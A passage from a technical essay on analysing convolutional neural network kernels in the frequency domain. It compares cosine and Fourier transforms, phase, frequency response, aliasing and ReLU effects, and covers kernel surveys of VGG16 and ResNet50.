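Part of the loss comes from having so few frequencies. Adding zeros to the row before the transform gives magnitudes at frequencies in between. At 1/6 cycle per pixel, the edge detector has a magnitude of 1.73 and the line detector 0.58. Hayes, Lim and Oppenheim (1980), in *Signal Reconstruction from Phase*, derived conditions under which magnitude alone determines a signal, so magnitudes can carry some geometric information. But adding zeros cannot distinguish a kernel from its negative or its half-turned copy, because all three have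 the same magnitude at every frequency.

### Phase in pictures and in kernels

Oppenheim and Lim (1981) gave the classic evidence that phase matters in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*. They took the Fourier transform of a photograph and rebuilt the image with its magnitudes intact but every phase set to zero, which left little of the original. When they instead kept the phases and set every magnitude to one, many features were still clearly identifiable. They also swapped the magnitudes of two photographs, and each hybrid looked most like the photograph that had supplied its phases.

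Similarly, a spoken sentence rebuilt from only the phases of its Fourier transform remained intelligible, while one rebuilt from only the magnitudes did not. Crystallographers had noticed the effect earlier. In 1961 Srinivasan combined the correct phases for one crystal with the magnitudes of a different structure, and the resulting map placed the atoms close to where the phases implied.

Oppenheim and Lim suggest that phase preserves the locations of events such as lines and points. At an edge, waves of many frequencies rise together. If their phases change, they rise in different places and the edge disappears, even though each wave keeps its amplitude. Oppenheim and Lim's second explanation is that a photograph's Fourier magnitudes fall off at high frequencies, so setting them all to one strengthens fine detail and sharpens edges without moving them. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979)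 had already warned that this argument is too imprecise to be a complete explanation.

How far does any of this apply to kernels? Oppenheim and Lim are careful here. They point out that the importance of phase in a whole picture does not by itself mean that the phase of an image filter needs particular attention, because a filter acts over a much shorter distance. But the experiment is easy to repeat on the Sobel kernel, with the origin at the centre:

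```
Sobel          Magnitudes only            Phases only
-1  0  1      -0.58   1.15  -0.58        0      0    0
-2  0  2      -1.15   2.31  -1.15       -0.58   0    0.58
-1  0  1      -0.58   1.15  -0.58        0      0    0
```

The magnitudes alone produce a detector of vertical lines. The phases alone produce a detector of vertical edges with the correct polarity, although it has lost the smoothing along the edge. (Three of the Sobel kernel's coefficients are zero and so have no phase. They stay at zero here. In practice, rounding errors may leave them with a tiny magnitude and an arbitrary angle, so a plot of phases should leave out coefficients with negligible magnitude.)

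Phase isn't always more informative than magnitude. A blur with the weights (1, 2, 1) has the Fourier coefficients 4, 1 and 1 when the origin is at the centre. All three have a phase of zero, as do those of (0, 1, 0), which leaves an image unchanged. Discarding the magnitudes therefore turns the blur into (0, 1, 0). In a similar example with sound, Oppenheim and Lim describe joining a sentence to its own reversal, with a click strong enough to make every phase zero. The phases alone would then reproduce only the click.

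They also state a theorem on when phase alone determines a row of N weights, up to a scale factor. The phases at N − 1 distinct frequencies between zero and the highest are enough if the polynomial with those weights as coefficients has no roots on the unit circle and no two roots that are conjugate reciprocals of each other. Apart from a single central weight, every exactly symmetric or antisymmetric row breaks this condition, including the Sobel profile and the blur. A photograph is very unlikely to have such symmetry, but a small kernel may well have it, so it is safest to keep both magnitude and phase for kernels.

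### The cosine transform as the Fourier transform of a mirrored row

The cosine transform gets its real coefficients by making the row symmetric before transforming it. Write the row k(0), …, k(N − 1), then write it again backwards. For (−1, 0, 1), this gives (−1, 0, 1, 1, 0, −1). The Fourier transform of the mirrored row, which has length 2N, is

Y(u) = Σ k(x) · [ e^(−πiux/N) + e^(πiu(x + 1)/N) ],

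with the sum running over the original N weights. The first exponential comes from a weight and the second from its mirror image. Taking e^(πiu/2N) outside the brackets leaves two conjugate exponentials, which add up to a cosine:

Y(u) = 2 · e^(πiu/2N) · Σ k(x) · cos( π(2x + 1)u / 2N ).

The sum on the right is the cosine transform without its scale factor. The cosine transform of a row is therefore the Fourier transform of the mirrored row, up to a scale factor and a phase factor that does not depend on the weights.

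For the Sobel profile, Y(1) = −3 − 1.732i. Dividing by 2e^(πi/6) gives −1.732, and multiplying by the scale factor √(2/3) gives −√2, the same coefficient that matrix multiplication gave earlier.

The phase factor appears because the centre of symmetry of the mirrored row lies halfway between two pixels. The MIT course handout *Discrete Cosine Transform* (2025) removes it by inserting a zero between every two samples of the mirrored row and shifting the result by one place. The centre of symmetry then falls on a sample, and the Fourier transform of this longer row is real.

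Mirroring also explains the half-integer frequencies. Pattern u completes u cycles over the mirrored length 2N, so it completes u/2 cycles over the kernel.

Another way to mirror a row is to reflect it around its last weight without repeating that weight. Strang (1999), in *The Discrete Cosine Transform*, shows that this gives a different cosine transform, type I. With three weights, its orthogonal patterns are (0.71, 1, 0.71), (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.71, −1, 0.71). None is flat, so none measures the plain sum of the weights. Strang attributes the popularity of type II to its flat first pattern.

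### Why it is not the real part of the Fourier transform

The cosine transform is not the real part of the Fourier transform, although people often describe it that way. If it were, the Sobel profile's gradient coefficient would be −1.5 with the origin at the first weight and 0 with the origin at the centre. An analyst who centred the kernel and discarded the imaginary parts would get zero for every coefficient, even though Sobel is one of the best-known edge detectors.

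A more careful version adds N zeros to the end of the row and takes a Fourier transform of twice the length. DSPRelated's *The Discrete Cosine Transform (DCT)* equates the real part of this transform with the cosine transform "except for the half-sample phase shift" and an unimportant scale factor. Without that shift, the patterns for three weights are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0.5, −0.5) and (1, −0.5, −0.5). The dot product of the first two is 1, so they are not orthogonal, and the squared coefficients cannot be read as shares of the row's energy.

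The correct relation applies the shift before taking the real part. It multiplies each coefficient of the double-length transform by e^(−πiu/2N), then adds the product's complex conjugate. Smith sets this as an exercise in *Mathematics of the Discrete Fourier Transform (DFT), with Audio Applications*. For the Sobel profile, the double-length coefficient at u = 1 is −1.5 − 0.866i. The multiplication turns it into −1.732, and adding the conjugate doubles that to −3.464.

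SoundSoftware's *1d Real-even DFTs (DCTs)*, a page of documentation for Fourier software, calls the cosine transform "really just a special case of the DFT". That is accurate if the DFT is applied to the row extended by its mirror image rather than to the original row.

### What happens at the ends

Mirroring also removes the jump that Frija-Altarac objects to. For example, a row of eight weights might rise steadily from 0 to 7. The Fourier transform treats the row as one period of a repeating signal, so the 7 is followed by another 0. In the mirrored row, the 7 is followed by another 7 and the values then go back down, which still leaves a corner, as MIT notes.

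The difference shows up in how the energy above zero frequency is distributed:

| Cosine coefficient | Share | Fourier frequency | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | 98.8% | u = 1 and 7 | 65.0% |
| u = 3 | 1.1% | u = 2 and 6 | 19.0% |
| u = 5 | 0.1% | u = 3 and 5 | 11.2% |
| u = 7 | under 0.01% | u = 4 | 4.8% |

The cosine coefficients with even u, apart from the constant, are all zero. A single real number thus describes the slope almost perfectly, while the first Fourier pair takes two real numbers and leaves out more than a third of the energy. The constant and first cosine coefficient together rebuild the row as

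(0.3, 0.8, 1.7, 2.9, 4.1, 5.3, 6.2, 6.7).

The constant and first Fourier pair rebuild it as

(2.5, 1.1, 1.1, 2.5, 4.5, 5.9, 5.9, 4.5).

The second row bends at both ends because a wave that completes a whole cycle has to return to its starting value. Frija-Altarac and Toews describe the same difference by saying that the cosine transform allows both periodic and antiperiodic boundaries. Past the end of the kernel, cosine patterns with even u repeat, and those with odd u repeat with their signs reversed. The antiperiodic patterns can end at the opposite of their starting value, as a slope does.

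The size of the kernel decides how much this matters. These are the shares of a straight slope that fall in the first cosine coefficient and the first Fourier pair:

| Weights in the row | First cosine coefficient | First Fourier pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 72.4% |
| 7 | 98.9% | 66.4% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 65.0% |

With three weights, there is no higher frequency for the jump to spread into, so Frija-Altarac's boundary argument doesn't apply to the 3×3 kernels that the thesis mainly studies. It does apply to the 7×7 kernels in the first layer of ResNet50 when a kernel has different values at opposite ends. For weights arranged in an actual ring, the Fourier basis has the right boundaries, unlike the cosine basis.

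### Real-valued ways to write the Fourier transform

An analyst who wants Fourier frequencies without complex numbers can record the cosine and sine amounts separately:

A(u) = Σ k(x) · cos(2πux/N) and B(u) = Σ k(x) · sin(2πux/N).

A(u) is the real part of F(u), and B(u) is the negative of its imaginary part. Each frequency needs only one A and one B, because the conjugate coefficient gives the same information. When the origin is at the centre of the kernel, A(u) measures a symmetric pattern and B(u) measures an antisymmetric one.

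The orthonormal scale factors are the same as the cosine transform's, except that when N is even, the fastest alternating pattern has the factor √(1/N), as the constant does. Strang considers these two exceptions the reason the real version is less attractive than the complex one. For a 3×3 kernel they are a very minor inconvenience.

The discrete Hartley transform combines each cosine and sine into one pattern:

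H(u) = Σ k(x) · [ cos(2πux/N) + sin(2πux/N) ].

The Hartley transform is named after Ralph Hartley, who introduced the continuous version in 1942. Ronald Bracewell proposed the discrete version in 1983. For a row of N weights, the discrete transform gives N real coefficients. Applying it twice and dividing by N recovers the row, so the same routine can compute both the transform and its inverse.

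These coefficients are real numbers, but they are no easier to interpret, and they still depend on the choice of origin. For three weights with the origin at the centre, the patterns for u = 1 and u = 2 are (−1.37, 1, 0.37) and its mirror image, and neither is recognisable as an edge or a line. The Sobel profile is an equal mixture of the two, with coefficients of 1.73 and −1.73. Moving the origin to the first weight changes the coefficients to −2.37 and −0.63. Their squares still add up to 6, but the first coefficient's share of the energy rises from half to 93%.

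### Notation and substance

For a row of three weights, separate sines and cosines with a centred origin lead somewhere surprising. The cosine pattern is (−0.5, 1, −0.5) and the sine pattern is (−0.87, 0, 0.87). Apart from sign and scale, these are (1, −2, 1) and (1, 0, −1), the stripe and slope of the cosine transform. The two transforms use the same patterns, and their coefficients are related by

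F(1) = √(3/2) · ( −C(2) + i · C(1) ),

where C(1) and C(2) are the orthonormal cosine coefficients. One Fourier coefficient is two cosine coefficients written as a single complex number. The real part gives the line and the imaginary part gives the edge. The magnitude adds their squares together, which is why it cannot tell an edge from a line.

In a 3×3 kernel, the same relation holds for the horizontal pair F(1, 0) and the vertical pair F(0, 1), with a factor of 3/√2 instead of √(3/2). So someone who already has the Fourier coefficients can centre the origin, keep one coefficient from each pair and read the gradient components from the imaginary parts. The two remaining pairs mix the four cosine patterns that have two nonzero indices. Unlike the cosine patterns, this mixture separates one diagonal from the other.

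For 3×3 kernels, the complex numbers, duplicate entries and changing phases are a matter of notation. Even the frequency of (1, 0, −1) depends on the basis, at 1/6 in the cosine transform and 1/3 in the Fourier transform. Strang's account of the two bases explains why. Each basis consists of eigenvectors of a matrix that measures how much each weight differs from its neighbours. When the ends of a three-weight row are mirrored, the slope (1, 0, −1) has eigenvalue 1 and the stripe (1, −2, 1) has eigenvalue 3. When the row is a ring, both have eigenvalue 3 because every weight is next to both of the others.

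With five or more weights, the Fourier and cosine patterns differ in shape as well as notation. For five weights, the lowest antisymmetric Fourier pattern is (−0.59, −0.95, 0, 0.95, 0.59), which turns back toward zero at the ends. The corresponding cosine pattern, with its sign reversed, is (−0.95, −0.59, 0, 0.59, 0.95), which rises throughout. Frija-Altarac's preference for cosines is therefore a convenience for 3×3 kernels but has a mathematical basis for larger ones, at least when the kernels resemble slopes. Discarding phase loses information at any size, but this loss comes from the choice of plot rather than from the Fourier transform.

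Sliding (−1, 0, 1) over a cosine wave produces a sine wave, so a cosine by itself cannot describe both the input and the output. Sliding the kernel over a complex wave returns the same wave multiplied by one complex number, whose magnitude gives the change in height and whose phase gives the shift. Strang calls this number the frequency response and considers this property the central point of Fourier analysis. Yip (2000), in a handbook chapter on sine and cosine transforms, warns that their rule for convolution is much more complicated. So although a small kernel's shape is easier to read from its cosine coefficients, its effect on a wave is easier to read from its Fourier coefficients.

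## Where cosine readings mislead, and how to check them

Cosine coefficients measure how much of each fixed pattern a kernel contains. They can be a poor guide to which waves in an image the kernel strengthens or suppresses, although Frija-Altarac also claims that they "directly reveal which spatial frequencies" a filter captures. The errors appear even in very small kernels, and a zero-padded Fourier transform detects most of them.

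### Diagonal lines

The two diagonal line detectors from the earlier example, the 3×3 identity matrix and its mirror image, have the cosine coefficients diag(1, 1, 1) and diag(1, −1, 1), and so the same energy shares. Their Fourier magnitudes are different, with u increasing to the right and v increasing downward:

```
Identity      Mirror image
3  0  0       3  0  0
0  0  3       0  3  0
0  3  0       0  0  3
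```

Apart from the constant component, each kernel has all its energy in one conjugate pair, and the pairs are different.

Subtracting 1/3 from every weight of the identity matrix leaves a single diagonal wave, (2/3) cos(120°(x − y)). The (1, 1) and (2, 2) cosine patterns are each a product cos a · cos b, so each contains two crossed waves of equal height. Adding equal amounts of the two patterns cancels one of the crossed waves, and subtracting them cancels the other. The relative sign of the two coefficients therefore determines the diagonal, and squaring the coefficients removes that sign. The sign of c(1, 1) alone is not enough to identify the diagonal, because the negative of the identity matrix also has c(1, 1) = −1.

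For a 3×3 kernel, the cosine coefficients give the energy in each diagonal wave:

E(x − y) = ½ [ (c(1, 1) + c(2, 2))² + (c(1, 2) − c(2, 1))² ]

E(x + y) = ½ [ (c(1, 1) − c(2, 2))² + (c(1, 2) + c(2, 1))² ]

Here x and y are measured in pixels, with x increasing to the right and y increasing downward. The two energies add up to the total energy in the four patterns with two nonzero indices. They are 2 and 0 for the identity matrix, and 0 and 2 for its mirror image. A large difference between them means the filter has a diagonal that the energy shares don't show.

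This check misses diagonal slopes. The kernel with rows (0, 1, 2), (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, −1, 0) has all its energy in the two gradient components, so both diagonal energies are zero. Its nine Fourier magnitudes are also the same as its mirror image's. The signs of the gradient components still give its angle. Padding the kernel with zeros before the Fourier transform also distinguishes it from its mirror image. At a horizontal frequency of 1/6 and a vertical frequency of −1/6, the kernel has a magnitude of 6.93 and its mirror image has a magnitude of 0.

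Ciurana, Mosella-Montoro and Ruiz-Hidalgo (2019) met the same problem in *Hybrid Cosine Based Convolutional Neural Networks*, where they designed filters whose frequencies the network learns. Their first formula multiplies a horizontal cosine by a vertical one. They say this product mixes two harmonics and cannot represent directional filters, so they add a second formula with a single wave, cos(w_x x + w_y y + φ), which can point in any direction.

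They trained both versions on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. In VGG-16, both performed about as well as ordinary convolution, though the directional version converged slightly more slowly. In ResNet50, both came close to the ordinary network but didn't match it. Directional waves brought no visible gain in accuracy, but this is only weak evidence about which formula better describes an ordinary kernel, because each filter in these tests used one spatial pattern for all its input channels.

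### A weight that moves

The row (1, 0, 0) has 33% of its energy in the constant component, 50% in the slope and 17% in the stripe. Moving the weight to the centre changes the shares to 33%, 0% and 67%. The two rows have the same effect on an image apart from a one-pixel shift, and both have Fourier magnitudes of 1, 1 and 1.

The effect is stronger in two dimensions. A 3×3 kernel with a single 1 at its centre copies its input, so it passes every frequency equally. Its cosine shares are 11% for (0, 0), 22% for each of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 44% for (2, 2). An analyst who read these shares as frequencies would wrongly conclude that the kernel favours high frequencies.

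In a corner, the same weight looks like a low-frequency kernel. The constant and gradient components then have 44% of the energy, compared with 28% in the middle of a side and 11% at the centre. The average over all nine positions is 33%, the baseline for random kernels. A layer could therefore appear to have learned lower frequencies when training had only moved weights away from the centre.

The shares change because each cosine pattern has a fixed position, and representing a shifted version also requires a matching sine pattern. Ulicny and colleagues point out that shifting a cosine by a quarter of its period turns it into a sine. They conclude that, ignoring the borders, cosine patterns applied to an image at suitable overlapping positions can give features as rich as those from the full Fourier transform.

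Their formula for the shift is N(1 + 4z)/2k pixels, where k is the pattern's index and z is any whole number. For a kernel of odd width, this is never a whole number of pixels, so a 3×3 kernel can only approximate the shift. The argument also concerns the features a network can compute from an image, and the coefficients of a single kernel still depend on position.

A cosine reading may mislead when one weight holds most of the kernel's energy, or when shifting the kernel by one pixel inside a larger array of zeros greatly changes a cosine component's share of the energy. This shift does not change the magnitudes of the zero-padded Fourier transform. Those magnitudes also omit the shift, so an analyst who needs to know where the kernel's output lands needs the phase too.

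### The frequency index and the frequency response

The row (−1, 0, 1) has a cosine frequency of 1/6 cycle per pixel and a three-point Fourier frequency of 1/3 cycle per pixel, but it responds most strongly to a frequency different from both.

To find that frequency, slide the row over the wave e^(2πifx). At position x it subtracts the value one pixel to the left from the value one pixel to the right:

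e^(2πif(x + 1)) − e^(2πif(x − 1)) = 2i sin(2πf) · e^(2πifx).

The output is the same wave multiplied by 2i sin(2πf). This multiplier, as a function of f, is the row's frequency response. Its magnitude is

```
frequency    0    1/12   1/6    1/4    1/3    5/12   1/2
magnitude    0    1.00   1.73   2.00   1.73   1.00   0
```

The response peaks at 1/4, where the wave repeats every four pixels. Each crest is then two pixels from the next trough, the same distance as between the row's two nonzero weights. At 1/2, pixels two apart are equal, so the row gives zero. The frequencies of the two indices, 1/6 and 1/3, lie on either side of the peak and have the same response.

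To get the response of a whole kernel:

1. Put the kernel in the top-left corner of a larger array of zeros, for example 64×64.
2. Take the Fourier transform of the array, without a scale factor. In NumPy, `np.fft.fft2(K, s=(64, 64))` does both steps.
3. Read the entry in column u and row v as the response at a horizontal frequency of u/64 and a vertical frequency of v/64. If an index is above 32, subtract 64 from it before dividing.
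4. Take the magnitude, which is the factor by which the kernel multiplies the height of that wave.

The entry at (0, 0) should equal the sum of the weights, and the mean of the squared magnitudes should equal the sum of the squared weights. A library that slides kernels without flipping them applies the complex conjugate of this response, which has the same magnitude. Padding with more zeros samples the same curve more finely but adds no information about the kernel. A three-point transform samples the curve only at 0 and ±1/3, so it misses the peak at 1/4.

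The Sobel kernel's response has magnitude 4 |sin 2πf| (1 + cos 2πg), where f is the horizontal frequency and g is the vertical frequency. It reaches its maximum of 8 at f = 1/4 and g = 0. For the plain edge kernel, which has three equal rows of (−1, 0, 1), the magnitude is 2 |sin 2πf| · |1 + 2 cos 2πg|, with a maximum of 6 at the same frequencies.

The Sobel kernel seems purer than the plain kernel when judged by frequency response. With f held at 1/4 and g at its highest value of 1/2, the Sobel kernel has no response, while the plain kernel still has a third of its maximum. The cosine shares suggest the opposite, because all the plain kernel's energy is in the horizontal gradient component, while the Sobel kernel has 11% of its energy in (1, 2). That (1, 2) component removes the unwanted response.

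Engineers call this unwanted response spectral leakage. *Spectral Leakage and Rethinking the Kernel Size in CNNs* (Tomen and van Gemert, 2021) treats a small kernel as a longer filter cut off abruptly. The cut spreads the filter's frequency response and adds ripples. Tapering the weights towards the edges reduces the ripples. The Sobel kernel's vertical profile, (1, 2, 1), is tapered this way.

To see whether training alone would produce tapered kernels, Tomen and van Gemert trained a single convolutional layer to predict the Fourier magnitudes of images made from three random waves. The ordinary 7×7 kernels still leaked, even though leakage directly increases the training error on this task. A layer with 11×11 kernels and a fixed taper predicted the magnitudes better, but they attribute part of the gain to the larger kernels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the taper.

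The share of the response's energy at frequencies of at most 1/4 along both axes is one measure of low-frequency content that does not depend on position. This region covers a quarter of all the frequencies, so the expected share for random weights is 25%.

| Kernel | Cosine share of constant and gradients | Response energy at or below 1/4 on both axes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 85% |
| Plain edge | 100% | 46% |
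| Sobel | 89% | 46% |
| Single weight, corner | 44% | 25% |
| Single weight, centre | 11% | 25% |
| Laplacian, centre −4 | 0% | 4% |
| Random, expected energy | 33% | 25% |

The two measures agree on the uniform kernel and the Laplacian. They disagree most on edge detectors, which are almost entirely low-frequency by cosine share but have more than half of their response energy outside the low region. Any description of a network's kernels as "mostly low-frequency" should therefore include the measure used.

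### Why responses multiply and cosine coefficients do not

The calculation for (−1, 0, 1) works for any kernel. Since an image is a sum of waves, each Fourier coefficient of the output is the input's coefficient multiplied by the kernel's response at that frequency. This is the convolution theorem, which FFT-based convolution relies on.

*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) proves the theorem by writing convolution as a circulant matrix. Each row is the row above shifted by one place, and the entry pushed off one end wraps around to the other. Every Fourier wave is an eigenvector of this matrix, and the eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of the vector that generates the matrix. For a small kernel, that vector is the kernel padded to the length of the input.

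The convolution matrix is circulant only if the image wraps around at its borders. On a ring of four pixels, sliding (−1, 0, 1) over (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0, −2, 0, 2), a wave of the same frequency and twice the height. With zeros beyond the ends instead, it gives (0, −2, 0, 1), which is no longer a single wave.

Van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025) note in *LFA applied to CNNs* that zero padding is the standard choice in image recognition. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) warns that the exact Fourier result does not hold with zero padding. With a 3×3 kernel, the discrepancy affects only the outermost ring of pixels. That ring is 12% of a 32×32 array but 44% of an 8×8 array, so the frequency response is a rougher guide in deep layers that work on small arrays.

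Cosine coefficients can't be multiplied in the same way. The blur (1, 2, 1) has the cosine coefficients 2.31, 0 and −0.82, so multiplying coefficient by coefficient would predict that it removes the slope (1, 0, −1) completely. But if the slope is mirrored at its ends, the blur turns it into (3, 0, −3). A blur that seems to erase slopes is a sign that cosine coefficients were multiplied this way.

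The frequency response gives the correct multipliers. For the blur, it is 2 + 2 cos 2πf, which equals 4, 3 and 1 at the cosine frequencies 0, 1/6 and 1/3. With mirrored ends, the blur multiplies the three cosine patterns by exactly these numbers.

The edge detector (−1, 0, 1) has no such multipliers, because it turns cosines into sines. It changes the mirrored slope into (−1, −2, −1), a mixture of the constant and stripe patterns.

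*Symmetric convolution and the discrete sine and cosine transforms* (Martucci, 1994) gives the general rule for convolution with these transforms. There are 16 of them, each suited to one kind of mirrored extension. One can convolve two sequences extended this way by transforming both, multiplying the coefficients and transforming back. The filter must be symmetric or antisymmetric, and ordinary convolution requires padding the data with zeros first. *A Convolution Property for Sinusoidal Unitary Transforms* (Yoshida, 1994) gives a similar result for symmetric filters.

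The three transforms in the procedure can differ. *Multiplication Symmetric Convolution Property for Discrete Trigonometric Transforms* (Kim and Rao, 2009) lists Martucci's 40 combinations. The combination that fits the blur uses a type I cosine transform for the filter and type II for the data, which is why the filter's type II coefficients gave the wrong answer.

A learned kernel is rarely exactly symmetric or antisymmetric, so describing it usually takes both cosine and sine coefficients. Reju, Koh and Soon (2007), in *Convolution Using Discrete Sine and Cosine Transforms*, compute both for arbitrary sequences on a ring. They then combine them as cosine × cosine − sine × sine and sine × cosine + cosine × sine, which is the rule for multiplying complex numbers. This recovers the half of the Fourier transform that the cosine transform lacks.

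In *Block DCT filtering using vector processing*, Amin-Naji and Aghagolzadeh (2017) use only cosine coefficients. To apply any 3×3 kernel to an 8×8 block with coefficients X, they compute AXB + XC + DXE, using five matrices built for that kernel. Their results matched direct filtering once they rounded the pixels to whole numbers. But each output coefficient can depend on many input coefficients, so the method gives no single multiplier per frequency that an analyst could read.

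### What one kernel's spectrum leaves out

When a filter adds up its kernels' outputs, they can cancel. Suppose a filter has the kernel (−1, 0, 1) for one channel and (1, 0, −1) for another. Each kernel responds strongly at 1/4 cycle per pixel, but if both channels contain the same image, the outputs sum to zero at every frequency. If one channel is the negative of the other, the outputs reinforce each other.

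For each frequency, van Betteray and colleagues collect the responses of all the kernels in a layer into a matrix with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. For the second layer of VGG-16, which has 4,096 kernels, each matrix is 64×64. The singular values of each matrix give the factors by which the layer can scale a wave of that frequency, depending on how the wave is distributed over the channels. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) uses the same kind of Fourier analysis, also with arrays that wrap around.

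Some layers also skip pixels. With a stride of two, a layer applies its kernel at every second pixel, so its output cannot represent input frequencies above 1/4 cycle per pixel. Waves of 1/8 and 3/8 cycle per pixel have the same values, 1, 0, −1 and 0, at every second pixel. The row (−1, 0, 1) responds to both with a magnitude of 1.41, and they cannot be distinguished by the frequency of the output. Signal engineers call this aliasing. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) notes that it has received relatively little attention in work on convolutional networks.

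Rectification, usually by a function called ReLU, creates frequencies that were not in its input. It turns the wave (1, 0, −1, 0) into (1, 0, 0, 0), which is the sum

¼ + ½ cos(πx/2) + ¼ cos(πx).

ReLU halves the height of the original wave and adds a constant and a wave of twice the frequency. No linear filter can add new frequencies. *DC is all you need* (Kechris, Dan and colleagues, 2024) derives the general result for continuous signals. When the input contains several frequencies, ReLU also produces their sums and differences, along with further combinations that quickly become weak.

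Applying ReLU a second time changes nothing, because no negative values remain, but a convolution in between can create new ones. Kechris and colleagues show that a deep enough stack of layers that each take differences between neighbours spreads a signal over the whole spectrum. If every layer averages instead, the kernels keep removing the high frequencies that ReLU adds. In a network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor, the early layers introduced frequencies at multiples of the heart rate, and average pooling later removed the higher ones.

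ReLU can also create frequencies lower than the original. *Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU* (2020) gives the example of a sine wave with 40 cycles per 100 samples, or 0.4 cycles per pixel. ReLU adds a wave of twice that frequency, but 100 samples can't represent 80 cycles, so the new wave appears to have 20, or 0.2 cycles per pixel. A kernel in the next layer that responds strongly to low frequencies may therefore be reacting to fine detail in the image.

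The constant that ReLU adds can be useful to a network. For a single continuous cosine, the constant is b/π, where b is the wave's amplitude after the kernel. Averaging the rectified output thus measures the kernel's frequency response. Kechris and colleagues used this to separate waves with frequencies around 3, 5 and 10 Hz, with one random two-weight kernel and no training. This is a toy problem, but it shows how a network can sort inputs by frequency with a kernel that does not look like a detector for any of those frequencies.

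None of these calculations shows which image frequencies a whole network relies on. To measure that, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, removed one frequency at a time from an image and recorded how much the network's score for a class changed. The change in score includes the effects of every channel, stride and rectifier, but it does not identify which kernel was responsible.

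### Choosing a basis

| Question | Suitable basis or measurement |
|---|---|
| Is a small kernel a blur, a slope or a stripe? | Cosine coefficients, with their signs |
| Which way does a slope point? | The two gradient components, with their signs |
| Which diagonal does a line detector follow? | Zero-padded Fourier magnitudes, or the two diagonal energies for a 3×3 kernel |
| Which waves does a kernel strengthen or suppress? | Zero-padded Fourier magnitudes |
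| How far does a kernel shift a wave? | Zero-padded Fourier phases, with the origin at the centre weight |
| What does a whole layer do to a wave, before rectification? | The matrix of Fourier responses at that frequency |
| Which image frequencies does the network rely on? | The change in its output when they are removed from the image |

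## Surveying the frequencies in a trained network

VGG16 has about 1.6 million 3×3 kernels, each with nine cosine coefficients. A survey reduces these to a few averages per layer, and two reasonable ways of averaging the same kernels can give results that differ by tens of percentage points.

### From one kernel to a layer

To survey a layer:

1. Compute the nine orthonormal cosine coefficients of every kernel, and save them with their signs.
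2. Divide each squared coefficient by the kernel's energy to get its energy share. Leave out kernels whose weights are all zero.
3. Average each of the nine shares over all the kernels in the layer.
4. Separately, add up the squared coefficients of all the kernels and divide by their total energy. This gives large kernels more weight.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with the network's random initial weights. Both averages should be close to 11.1% per component, or 33.3% for the constant and gradient components together.

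Suppose a layer has nine weak kernels with random contents and an energy of 1 each, and one strong kernel with an energy of 100, of which 95% is in the three lowest components. The energy share of those components is 39.5% by step 3 and 89.9% by step 4. Step 3 describes a typical kernel, while step 4 mostly describes the kernels with the most energy.

Individual kernels vary too much to compare with the baseline. If the weights are normally distributed, about one random kernel in ten has 62% or more of its energy in the three lowest components. The average varies much less, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points over 192 random kernels, the number in VGG16's first layer.

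A second baseline shuffles the nine weights within each trained kernel. Shuffling preserves the constant component, because the sum of the weights stays the same, and on average it spreads the remaining energy evenly over the other eight components. A shuffled kernel with half its energy in the constant component would therefore have an expected 50% + 50% × 2/8 = 62.5% in the three lowest components, without any spatial pattern, so a survey should report the constant and gradient components separately.

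Layers also differ greatly in how many kernels they have. Five of VGG16's thirteen convolutional layers contain 80% of its kernels, so an average over all kernels mostly describes those five. Averaging the layer means instead gives the 192 kernels of the first layer as much weight as the 262,144 kernels in each of those five.

### VGG16 and ResNet50

Frija-Altarac and Toews made the main measurement on VGG16 and ResNet50 networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They averaged the kernels' shares, as in step 3. The constant and gradient components held 79% of the energy in VGG16, 2.4 times the random baseline, and 62% in ResNet50, 1.9 times the baseline.

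Each network has more than a million 3×3 kernels, so chance can't explain these figures. It is less clear how much of the 62% reflects spatial arrangement, since shuffled kernels with about half their energy in the constant component would reach the same total. Training experiments in which the gradient components add a lot of accuracy are better evidence that these components matter.

The gap between the two networks may also come from weak, leftover kernels with random contents. If these made up 37% of a network's kernels and the rest matched VGG16's average of 79%, the overall average would be 62%. Frija-Altarac's thesis assumes that most trained filters have little effect on a network's performance, so it is plausible that a network has many such kernels. Weighting the average by energy would test this explanation.

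According to the thesis, which charts each 3×3 layer separately, the results are similar throughout both networks. The last layer may be an exception. In both networks, the vertical axis of its chart extends higher than those of the other layers, so one component probably holds a larger share there.

For ResNet50, the measurement excludes the 7×7 kernels of the first layer and the 1×1 kernels, which hold about half of the network's weights. Frija-Altarac and Toews acknowledge that neither network is still state of the art and say they chose both for their simple, well-known structure. Their percentages shouldn't be applied to newer networks without a new measurement.

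### Symmetry and depth

The energy shares do not show whether a kernel treats all directions alike. For this, Frija-Altarac and Toews compare a kernel's symmetric part, which is its average over all quarter-turns and reflections, with the antisymmetric remainder. Their symmetry ratio is

β² = energy of the antisymmetric part / energy of the kernel.

The saddle pattern (1, 1) therefore has β² = 1, although a half-turn leaves it unchanged. The odd share computed from the imaginary parts of centred Fourier coefficients uses the half-turn instead, so the two measures can disagree completely:

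| Kernel | β² | Share that changes sign under a half-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel | 100% | 100% |
| Laplacian | 0% | 0% |
| Saddle | 100% | 0% |
| Vertical line, three rows of (−1, 2, −1) | 50% | 0% |
| Single weight in a corner | 75% | 50% |
| Random, expected share | 66.7% | 44.4% |

The saddle is a problem for using β² to predict how quickly a kernel followed by rectification moves image content. Ten rounds of applying mixtures of the constant and horizontal gradient patterns to a single bright pixel moved its centre of mass 4.7 pixels with β² = 0.25 and 10 pixels with β² = 1. But Frija-Altarac notes that the saddle produces no displacement, because its positive weights are balanced around the centre. A high β² therefore predicts movement only if gradients make up most of the antisymmetric part.

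The random baseline for β² follows from counting dimensions. The symmetric part of a 3×3 kernel has three free numbers: the centre, the side average and the corner average. The antisymmetric part has the other six. If the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the energies of the two parts are proportional to chi-squared variables with three and six degrees of freedom. The ratio β² then has a Beta(6/2, 3/2) = Beta(3, 1.5) distribution, with a mean of 2/3.

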